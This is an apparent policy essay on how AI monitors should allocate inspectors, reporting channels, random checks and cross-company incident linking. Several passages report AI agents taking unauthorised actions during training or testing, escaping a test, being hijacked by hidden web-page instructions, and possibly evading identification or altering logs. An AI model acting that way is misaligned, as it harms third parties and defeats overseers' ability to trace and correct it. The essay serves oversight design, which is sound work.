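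Gibson, Millard and colleagues, in *Application of a theoretical simulator* (2025), compared three ways to look for invasive species at sea. Inspectors could visit sites at random, in proportion to their risk, or in proportion to the cube of their risk, so that a site with twice the risk got eight times the visits. When risk was concentrated at a few sites, favouring those sites generally found the species sooner. But plans that favoured risky sites, particularly the one using the cube, also failed more often to find the species within the period studied. Judging a monitor only by its average detection time would hide these failures, because the average leaves out hazards it never found.

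### Severity and early detection

So far, the model gives equal value to finding a chatbot's bad travel advice and finding the theft of a frontier model. In *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, Hauser and McCarthy (2009) object to ignoring such differences in harm in ecology, where surveillance has typically gone to the places a species is most likely to be. They also consider what the species could damage in each place and how easily people could find and control it there.

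In the AI model, the monitor can multiply each *p* by the harm it expects from a hazard at that place. If hazards at developers are ten times as harmful as the rest, in the spread where 60% of hazards show first in deployments, the best split gives developers 6.2 instead of 2.2, compute 1.0 instead of 2.0, and deployments 2.9 instead of 5.9. The monitor then finds 39% of hazards instead of 49%, but these account for 75% of the expected harm instead of 60%.

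A guess about severity can easily outweigh every other number in the model. If hazards at developers were about 90 times as harmful or more, the model would assign all ten teams there, even though 80% of hazards first appear elsewhere. Nobody has good evidence on whether the right multiplier is ten or a hundred. People who worry most about catastrophes and people who worry most about everyday harm could agree on every other number and still want very different budgets. One sensible response is to set a minimum for each place before debating the multiplier.

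Finding a hazard early can also be worth more than finding it late. *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* points out that weaker surveillance gives a species time to grow and spread before anyone notices, which raises the damage and the cost of control. Similarly, promptly finding Anthropic's visa application from May could have prevented the 19 in August.

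To account for timing, the monitor can multiply *p* by the share of the harm that it could still prevent. Say that share is 90% for hazards that first appear at developers, 80% at compute and only 30% in deployments, where people may already be hurt. If 60% of hazards still appear first in deployments, the best split becomes 3.7 units for developers, 4.0 for compute and 2.3 for deployments. This split would prevent 30% of the harm, compared with 27% for the plan that ignored timing and put 5.9 units on deployments. In this case, accounting for timing prevents only slightly more harm, even though it changes the split a lot.

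How often the teams look may matter more. If a team reads a developer's logs once a quarter, a new warning sign goes unseen for an average of six and a half weeks. If the team reads the same number of pages in weekly batches, the average delay is three and a half days.

### What workplace inspections can teach

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, has far fewer inspectors than workplaces to inspect. It and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024).

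From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a program that targeted workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it listed about 3,500 of the worst and about 7,000 more that were nearly as bad. When a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses this random selection to compare similar workplaces that were and weren't inspected. Monitors can rarely make such a fair comparison.

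They found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. They then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections:

- By going where it expected inspections to prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented up to twice as many.
- By going where it expected the most injuries, it could have prevented nearly as many as that.

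Either approach would have been worth up to $850 million over ten years.

The 9% figure calls for some caution. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the analysis the researchers had planned in advance found a drop of 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the difference arises because OSHA later inspected many of the comparison workplaces, and the planned analysis didn't correct for this. Even the smaller drop would make inspections good value for the public, since 0.8 injuries cost about $43,000 at the researchers' estimate of about $53,500 per serious injury, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

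OSHA's mistake was to base its lists on injury rates from two years earlier. A factory may have had a bad year by chance or repaired its machines since. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* adds that targeting by injury rate leads inspectors to many firms that follow the rules. This targeting also misses firms that report their injuries inaccurately, or whose dangerous conditions haven't hurt anyone yet.

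An AI monitor should send its staff where hazards are likely now, rather than to whichever company reported the most incidents last year. Signs of a likely hazard include a new agent with access to payments and a sharp rise in internal use.

The other lesson is to consider what will change after a visit. Suppose one developer has ten weaknesses and ignores every recommendation, while another has four and repairs them all. If the monitor can't force either to act, a team that wants to prevent harm should visit the second. But a regulator that always followed this advice would reward stubborn companies by leaving them alone. It could still visit the first developer to collect evidence for lawmakers or the public, a benefit that OSHA's injury figures don't measure.

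### What does not carry over to AI

Johnson and colleagues could train their software on thousands of workplaces that kept injury records under the same rules. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and one may record as an incident what another treats as an ordinary test result, so no algorithm could learn from them which inspections work. There are enough deployers for such a study, but they would have to report incidents consistently, and a regulator would have to choose some of them at random for inspection.

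Workplaces also seem to have responded little to OSHA's targeting. In the study's online appendix, Johnson and colleagues compare workplaces just above and just below the cutoffs for OSHA's lists. Being just above a cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points. But among workplaces that OSHA didn't inspect, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below it. The researchers also didn't find a suspicious number of firms reporting injury rates just under the cutoff. Firms would have found it hard to aim for that, because OSHA usually moved the cutoff every year and didn't tell them they were on a list until an inspector arrived.

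AI companies know much more about who is watching them. California's compute threshold and the American limit on remote access to chips are public numbers, and a customer can easily rent 750 H100s instead of 760 to stay under a limit. The people most worth finding may also change their plans when they learn where the monitor is looking. Fungi and bacteria don't, so the studies of plants and invasive species are a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

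If a criminal could operate equally well at any of the three places and knew how the regulator had divided its staff, the plan of 6.0, 4.0 and 0 would fail because the criminal would choose deployments, where there are no staff. The safest plan against such a person makes the chance of discovery the same everywhere. The regulator must therefore put the most staff where each unit finds the least, with 1.3 units on developers, 2.2 on compute and 6.5 on deployments. It then has a 48% chance of finding the criminal, whichever place they choose.

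That allocation would be an inefficient way to look for accidents. If hazards were mostly at developers and stayed there, the regulator would find 48% of them instead of 80%. A badly built test stays where it is when inspectors arrive, and anyone training a very large model can't avoid using thousands of chips. Fraudsters can switch from a hosted service to a downloaded model in an afternoon, so they are a better reason to keep staff on deployments even when most known hazards are at developers.

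## Finding what targeted monitoring misses

A monitor decides where to send its staff mostly from what it has already found. If it has been looking in the wrong places, its records may never reveal the mistake. This can happen if the monitor looks only for hazards it already knows, or if activity moves to places it doesn't watch. Places it never visits may also look safe because they produce no findings, and its definition of a reportable event may exclude a new kind of problem.

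### Looking only for known hazards

Suppose a regulator lists the ten worst AI hazards anyone has described, writes a test for each and trains its staff to run the tests. After three years, it will have excellent records on those ten hazards and almost no information about any others.

Most frontier AI developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they will evaluate and control their most advanced models. These frameworks cover similar risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on hacking, and on models that act autonomously. A minority add harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Several companies added harmful manipulation in 2025, years after researchers began warning about it.

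Tests can be just as narrow. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts publicly disclosed failures of AI agents into twelve categories. It reports that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, an existing test set, fall into three of those categories. In each case, an attacker has hidden instructions in material that the agent reads. A developer whose agent passed every case would still not know how it performs in the other nine categories.

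### What developers promise to look for

Developers could make up for a regulator's short list by searching for new hazards themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked whether twelve companies had committed to doing this. It scored each company's safety framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 50% for addressing it moderately well and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Two other researchers reviewed all the initial scores for consistency.

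Three of the results concern unknown hazards:

| What the framework should contain | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk, such as testing without a fixed list of dangers | Nine scored 0%, and the other three 10% at most |
| A process for spotting new kinds of risk after a model's release | Nine scored 10% or less; Meta and Cohere scored highest, at 50% |
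| A way of adding newly found risks to the company's risk models | Ten scored 10% or less; Meta scored highest, at 75% |

Meta did best because it plans workshops with experts to identify new threats and promises to design new tests for them. But its process starts only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. Stelling and colleagues point out that this could miss a model that is dangerous at a lower level of ability. OpenAI promised more in an earlier version of its framework than it does now. It set up a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

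The researchers scored documents, so a company that searches for new hazards without promising to do so would still get a zero. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper, but this didn't count towards its score. The scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders can't rely on companies' commitments to find new hazards, but weaker evidence that companies aren't looking for them. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42.

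The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (July 2025) had produced similar results, giving OpenAI 3% for identifying unknown risks and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 0%. This item made up 20% of the risk identification score, which made up 25% of the total, so a company that ignored unknown risks would have lost only five points out of 100.

The same institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, looked again a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and summarises what their frameworks provide for finding unknown risks:

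| Company | Provision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Literature reviews, expert advice, its own research, monitoring of released models and investigation of serious incidents, but no specified search for new kinds of risk before release |
| OpenAI | Adversarial testing and payments to people who find weaknesses |
| Google DeepMind | A commitment to keep assessing whether other kinds of risk may arise |
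| Meta | Exercises to work out whether new abilities could bring new risks |
| xAI | No explicit process |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | No published framework |

The index doesn't score these provisions separately, so nobody can calculate how much they have improved since 2025. A regulator could learn more by asking each company how many hours its staff spent last quarter looking for hazards outside its list, and what they found.

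### Activity that moves

A monitor can also pick the right target at first and then miss misuse that moves elsewhere. Suppose fraudsters run 100 scams a month through a hosted chatbot and 20 through downloaded models. The regulator persuades the chatbot's developer to screen requests more carefully. A year later, fraudsters run 60 scams a month through each. The regulator, which counts only scams on the hosted service, records a 40% fall, although the total hasn't changed.

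A monitor can lose access to records even when nobody is trying to evade it, because companies that switch to open-weight models to save money take their records with them.

To distinguish a real fall in scams from a move to another tool, a monitor needs a measure that doesn't depend on which tool people use. In this example, banks would still receive 120 complaints a month. If complaints stay level while the developer detects fewer scams, the regulator should suspect that the scams have moved.

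### Places that look safe because nobody looks

If a monitor assigns staff according to past findings, the places with the most findings get the most staff, who then find more. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police patrols.

In their model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, and an urn holds red balls for one and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The unvisited neighbourhood gains no balls, even if crimes occurred there that day.

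Suppose both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with nine red balls and one black. The red neighbourhood will get 90% of the patrols on average, however long the process runs. Police will therefore tend to record about nine times as much crime there as in the other neighbourhood, which will seem to justify the patrols.

The result is more extreme when the crime rates differ. If an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the process eventually sends every patrol to the second. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would split them about 48 to 52.

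Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded drug incidents and another, chosen at random, had seven. But estimates based on public-health data, which didn't depend on where police had patrolled, put drug use in the second area at 64% of the level in the first. In proportion to estimated drug use, the second area should have had 39% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with none.

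Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can call the police from a neighbourhood that has no patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 66% of the patrols, much closer to the correct 61%. That calculation optimistically assumes that residents of both areas report crimes at the true rate. The researchers warn that their analysis and remedy are less reliable without this assumption.

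Their remedy is to discount discoveries in places that get many visits. If patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods on 90% of days, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those in the other. In simulations, the patrols then settled close to the correct split. A monitor can get the same effect without discarding anything by dividing the number of findings in each place by the number of visits.

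Neither correction works for a place that is never visited, because the lack of findings there doesn't show whether it has problems. The AI regulator that put six teams on developers, four on compute and none on deployments would have this problem with deployments. Its managers might notice the gap sooner because, unlike the software, they can also learn about incidents from the news. But when they set next year's budget, they will still have extensive monitoring records on developers and none on deployments.

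Public databases have the same weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that its counts depend on who publishes. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site, and companies that disclose their failures carefully become more visible. A regulator that used these counts to choose targets would send inspectors to the most candid companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' financial filings, notes that incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

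### Definitions that leave out new kinds of harm

A monitor with staff in the right place may still miss a hazard because the event doesn't meet the criteria for reporting. For example, California's officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

The wording of a definition can exclude whole types of harm. Under the American state laws, the more than 50 deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic must come from "a single incident". If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 towns over a year, a lawyer could argue that these were 60 incidents with one death each. Companies' own definitions can be even narrower. The Future of Life Institute says Meta's framework covers a risk only if its effects would be felt immediately because nothing could feasibly be done to remedy them. A slow decline in users' mental health is unlikely to meet that test.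 OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Researchers face the same problem when deciding which organisations to include. *Whose Risks Count?* covers only companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because those companies file public statements of their risks. This excludes OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The Future of Life Institute also admits that its measures of current harm leave out effects such as AI-associated psychosis and damage to education, and treats its results as a minimum.

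A simple way for a monitor to reduce this problem is to add an "other" category with a free-text box to its reporting form. Someone then has to read the responses. If 500 arrive each month and each takes five minutes, reading them will take about 42 hours a month. When several people describe the same unfamiliar problem, the monitor can give it its own category.

### Who found the problem first

One simple test for blindness is to record who first noticed each incident. Suppose a regulator learns of 50 incidents in a year, and outsiders such as victims, journalists or independent researchers found 20 of them first. The overall figure of 40% is hard to interpret, but a breakdown by place is more useful:

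| Place | Incidents | First found by outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Compute | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Deployments | 18 | 15 | 83% |

The regulator is clearly bad at finding problems in deployments. But the low figure for developers may mean that its inspectors are good or that nobody else can see inside the companies. To find out which, it could give an outside evaluator access to one developer for a month and count the new problems the evaluator finds. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood was a short version of this test.

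The share of incidents that outsiders find first can rise even when the regulator's inspectors are working as well as before. It will probably rise, for example, if the regulator opens a telephone line for the public. The regulator should therefore look at the number of incidents each group finds as well as the share.

### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

The share found by outsiders covers only incidents that somebody noticed. A method called capture–recapture can estimate how many escaped everyone.

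Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose they catch 40 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 30, and 10 of those have marks. Since a third of the second catch is marked, probably about a third of all the fish in the lake are, so the lake holds about 120.

Two lists of incidents work the same way. Suppose a regulator's inspectors list 40 incidents, a public reporting line lists 30, and 10 incidents are on both:

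| | On the public list | Not on the public list |
|---|---|---|
| **On the inspectors' list** | 10 | 30 |
| **Not on the inspectors' list** | 20 | Unknown |

To estimate the missing number, multiply the incidents found only by the inspectors by those found only by the public, and divide by those found by both:

30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 60 different incidents and the estimated total is 120, so an estimated 60 are on neither list. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula to estimate how many deaths are missing from both official and church records.

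With numbers this small, the answer is rough. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a corrected version, known as Chapman's formula, which here gives a total of about 115:

(41 × 31 ÷ 11) − 1 ≈ 115

A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 70 to 160. The regulator could conclude that it is probably missing many incidents, but it couldn't tell whether that means ten or a hundred.

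**When the lists depend on each other.** The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose 200 incidents happened. Two independent lists of 40 and 30 would have about six in common (40 × 30 ÷ 200). But if both lists rely on the same newspapers, they might share 10, and the formula would again give 120, which is 80 too few.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how this can happen in Norway. When someone dies at work and the police and labour inspectors hear about it, the doctor who examines the body probably hears too and records a work-related death. Cases that reach one register are therefore more likely to reach the others, so the estimate is too low.

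Dependence between sources can also make the estimate too high. This would happen if AI companies reported to a confidential register mainly the incidents that had stayed out of the press, because the register and a news database would then have few incidents in common.

Two lists are not enough to test directly for dependence between them. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, although only one of the studies it reviewed had done so. The Bohol researchers found that two of their official sources were closely connected, so they merged them and compared the result with the church records. People monitoring AI could likewise merge the AI Incident Database with the OECD's incident monitor, since both rely largely on news, and compare the combined list with hospital reports or complaints to banks.

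Someone comparing the lists also has to decide which entries describe the same event. The OECD's monitor can list one incident several times, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. If a clerk overlooks three of the 10 matches in the example, the estimated total rises from 120 to 171 (40 × 30 ÷ 7).

The number of unseen incidents is also a poor measure of how much harm they did. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) records which of several reporting systems picked up each known incident and how many people died in it. It then estimates how many incidents no system reported and how many people died in them. An AI monitor could estimate the money lost to unreported fraud in a similar way, if banks and police recorded the amounts in the cases they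 knew about.

No matter how many lists a monitor has, capture–recapture can't estimate the number of incidents that have no chance of appearing on any of them, such as most wrongful rejections by the landlords' screening tool.

### Bringing in more reports

Open reporting channels let people describe harm in places where the monitor has no staff. They are fairly cheap to set up, and most of the expense is in reading the reports. Sorting 10,000 reports a year at 20 minutes each would take about two full-time staff, before anyone investigates a case. Reports will come mostly from people who know the channel exists, so the monitor should advertise it where it currently receives the fewest reports.

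Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has seen but not disclosed. Their reports are few, but each may be very valuable. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 90% for encouraging staff to speak up. In the version of its framework they assessed, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the executive in charge of the framework. But the channel was for reporting breaches of the framework, so an engineer who noticed a danger it didn't foresee would have had no breach to report. A better channel would accept any serious safety concern.

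Other companies offer whistleblowers less protection. The Future of Life Institute found reasonable written protections at Meta but thought the company undermined them by enforcing an agreement not to criticise it. The institute recommended that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai establish and publish whistleblowing policies. A regulator can help by running its own reporting channel, although it will need lawyers to protect its sources and technical staff to check their claims. Whistleblowers may still have the most to lose, because reporting could end their careers in a small industry.

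Searching public posts can also reveal hazards that nobody thought to report. People often share screenshots of a chatbot's strange behaviour without considering it an incident. If software picked out 2,000 promising posts a month and a person spent three minutes on each, the reading would take 100 hours a month. Some posts will be jokes or fakes, and private conversations won't appear. The monitor should therefore use posts to decide what to investigate, and not treat their number as a measure of harm.

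### Adding random checks

Random checks can find hazards that nobody has reported, in places that nobody suspects. The number of checks depends on how common the hazard is. If it appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* random checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% chance of finding at least one example of a hazard requires checking about 3 ÷ *p* randomly chosen conversations, where *p* is the share of conversations in which the hazard appears. A hazard that appears in one conversation in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. If the person checking recognises it only half the time, both figures double, to 6,000 checks and 1,000 hours.

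Staff may recognise an unfamiliar hazard much less than half the time. The monitor can measure their detection rate by adding known bad conversations to the sample. If it plants 20 and staff flag 12, they are catching 60%, and at that rate the monitor needs about 5,000 checks. The planted conversations should include odd cases that aren't on anyone's list, because using only familiar ones would overstate how much staff catch.

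The monitor also has to sample from the whole area it wants to learn about. Three thousand conversations from one clinic would reveal little about other clinics. Downloaded models have no central set of conversations to sample. The monitor could instead survey a random sample of households about fraud and other harm, much as the public-health data in Oakland measured drug use without relying on arrests.

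The usual objection to random checks is that they waste scarce inspectors' time on places where nothing is wrong. This is true for very rare hazards, where reports work better.

For more common hazards, the monitor can also use the random checks to learn about its targeting, which the objection doesn't account for. Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 deployments and considers 1,000 of them risky. It can inspect 500 a year, and randomly chooses 450 from the risky group and 50 from the rest.

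| | Risky group | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Inspected | 450 | 50 |
| Problems found | 45 | 2 |
| Problems per inspection | 10% | 4% |
| Estimated problems in the whole group | 100 | 360 |

If the regulator had used those 50 inspections on the risky group too, it would have expected to find five problems instead of two. But the random checks showed that as many as three-quarters of the problems may be outside the group it was targeting. Two findings are too few to be sure, since the true number of problems outside the group could easily be under 100 or over 1,000. They are still a good reason to make more random checks there next year.

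Tax offices use the same combination. The US Internal Revenue Service chooses most returns for audit because they look suspicious, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formula that picks out suspicious returns. Without the random audits, it would update that formula with data from returns the formula had already chosen.

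A whole agency can also make random checks with only a small drop in its chance of finding a hazard. In the earlier allocation model, with hazards concentrated at developers, moving one of the ten teams to random checks lowers that chance from 80.5% to 78.5%, even if that team finds nothing. The team's four people could make about 36,000 ten-minute checks a year, enough for a 95% chance of finding a hazard that appears in one conversation in 12,000, if they always recognise it.

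Random selection has to work differently at frontier developers because there are so few of them. An inspector who already visits all five can choose at random which week's test logs to read, so that a company can't predict which ones will be checked. A very small office could ask the developers to draw and check the samples themselves, and then recheck a few from each. The office would have to pick the dates and the sampling method, because a company that chose its own sample could leave out logs it didn't want read.

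## Linking reports and moving the targets

Inspections, incident reports and random checks produce records, but a single record seldom shows what caused an incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patient files. The hospital can see the commands, when they ran and the network address they came from. The cloud company that owns the address can see which customers were using it. The model's developer can see a session in which somebody's software sent a request for help with a login page.

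The cloud company shares that address among 400 customers. The developer handled 9,000 sessions about login pages that hour, nearly all for programmers fixing their own websites. If the two companies compare lists, they may find that 20 of the 400 customers were using the developer's model at the time. The hospital's log can then show which of the 20 sent the same commands in the same seconds.

No one can work out the cause until then. The account's owner may have ordered the attack, a hidden instruction on a web page may have hijacked the agent, or the agent may have gone beyond an innocent task. The hospital's log would look the same in each case, although one calls for the police and another for retraining the model.

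TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, counts about 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. In each, an agent took unauthorised actions during training or testing, and about half reached an outside party. One of those cases involved Australia's Medicare portal, whose operators heard from OpenAI 84 days after the breach.

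The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but this shortens only the delay between finding an incident and reporting it. The Philadelphia police learned where the false homicide tip came from after 81 days, 72 of which passed before Anthropic found it.

### Connected monitoring

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) proposed in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments routinely link such records. A government would combine information such as how widely firms use a model and what harm follows, then link its findings to a particular remedy, for example a new safeguard.

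Three rejected job applicants might complain about three different employers. If usage data show that all three employers, and 400 others, screen applications with the same tool, the complaints probably concern one hazard that can be fixed in one place.

Stein and colleagues list information that governments could start requesting, with the drawbacks of each kind. These are some of their suggestions:

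| Information | Who usually has it | What it could show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use by sector | Company hosting the model | Whether a critical sector depends on one model | Competitors could learn where the market has gaps |
| Purpose of requests, such as screening job applications | Application developer | Which uses to examine first | The same commercial risk |
| How much applications use tools such as web browsers | Application developer | How far systems can act by themselves | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
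| Anonymised chats, shared with users' consent | Application developer | Over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and people who agree to share may be untypical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Developer or host | The scale of misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures |

One recommendation is to request a few figures, check whether they were useful and then decide what to ask for next. Voluntary requests are quick, but the most cooperative companies will supply the most data, which biases the results. A legal duty to report avoids this only if officials know what to ask for. Britain's Office for National Statistics has experience of both methods, since it receives aggregated data from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys.

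The paper is a proposal and doesn't report a trial. Its evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, and accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries.

Since 2024, companies and the US government have mostly built links that start from developers. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete improvements at its members but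 doesn't describe any.

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency ask these organisations to share incidents and near misses with them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Hoefer notes that the Super Intelligence Force has also put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches.

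None of these arrangements would help the hospital much. TechRadar complains that the October guidance is written for organisations that train or test agents, while the victims were doing neither when the agents reached them. The arrangements also don't give the government regular figures on who uses which models for what. Stein and colleagues wanted to combine such figures with incident reports.

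### Making the records match

The October guidance counts an event as a control incident only if the agent acted without instructions from its operator or an attacker. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised payments and machinery movements as examples.

The hospital can't apply that definition because it doesn't know what instructions the agent had. A common report form should therefore start with what each party can observe, such as the time, the address, the commands and the damage. The cause can stay "unknown" until somebody matches the reports.

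The Frontier Model Forum argues for narrow definitions of reportable incidents, because broad ones could bury serious cases under trivial reports. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, whereas GovAI wants developers to report them. The Forum's members would have to write the reports, so they have an interest in limiting them, but their concern about too many trivial reports is still valid.

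Narrow definitions can also create loopholes. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then didn't report thefts of that data even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study that Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

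An identifier for an AI agent could work like a car's number plate. The company running the agent would attach a code to the agent's requests, and the websites receiving them would record it. Only the company or a registry could look up which account and session the code belonged to. If the Philadelphia tip had carried such a code, the police could have asked Anthropic about it in July.

An agent trying to avoid identification could drop its code or copy another's. A gateway that all the agent's traffic has to pass through should therefore sign the code with a digital signature that the agent can't produce. The October guidance already recommends a monitored gateway for agents in testing. Signed codes wouldn't stop an agent that finds a way around the gateway, as OpenAI's agents found ways out of their test, or a criminal running a downloaded model. But if most honest agents carried codes,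 a website could look more closely at automated visitors that didn't.

Companies need to keep the original logs of an incident because investigators often can't reproduce it by running the agent again. An AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems that participants raised at a NIST workshop in May. The agent must not be able to change the logs. The victim's log is especially valuable because the victim's own system wrote it.

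Both sides also have to keep their logs long enough. A website that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had only six days left to find and save them when OpenAI notified Australia on day 84. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, and by then the website's logs would have been gone. A year would be a safer minimum for records of automated visits. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

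### Who should receive the reports

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it |
| Senders and receivers | Users, victims, other outsiders, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss, or harm |
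| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing with others in the field, public disclosure, an audit or action by a regulator |

The paper then compares nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few of their reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will probably keep quiet, so an industry that wants both usually needs a separate channel for each.

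Mandatory channels generally cover severe harm and send reports to a regulator. They can produce most of the information a regulator gets. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally required to report submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Mandatory reporting may also change behaviour. When states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average.

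Voluntary channels are better for near misses, which are far more common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. The best-known voluntary channel is aviation's, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. The agency removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone.

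NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left. So a trusted host and a promise of confidentiality aren't enough if companies see no benefit. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and employees have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government body. People harmed by AI will probably also complain first to the deployer, so a monitor that wants their reports needs a way to get complaints from deployers.

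Confidentiality makes reports harder to link. If the receiving body deletes the company's name, the time and the network address, nobody can match the report with the hospital's. The body should match reports before removing identifying details, and share only the cleaned version.

Linking reports also requires someone who can demand answers. A voluntary body can ask a developer whether its agents contacted a hospital on a certain night, but the developer may not answer. In one workable arrangement, the voluntary body would match the reports and a regulator could compel answers about serious harm. The regulator would use that power in response to the victim's report, and the voluntary reports would stay confidential.

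### An exchange between model and cloud companies

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the policy institute IAPS, proposes two ways to match records faster. The first is a common standard for alerts, which would make reports of attacks by agents clearer and easier to act on. The second is an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" of the main model and cloud companies, which would detect and disrupt agents that attack others. The memo also proposes permanent, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure.

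In July, Hugging Face could have sent such an exchange a standard alert with the times of the attack and the addresses involved, and every member would have searched its own traffic for them. OpenAI might then have found the match several days before July 20, when it connected its agents with the break-in. The search would have worked only if OpenAI had kept records of the agents' outgoing traffic and the agents hadn't altered those records.

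The memo doesn't settle who would run the exchange or whether members would have to respond to alerts. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious starting point, because its members Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run large clouds. But its agreement covers only six companies, and a victim needs to be able to send an alert without being a member. An exchange would also need night staff, since an agent can do a great deal of damage overnight.

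### Privacy and sensitive data

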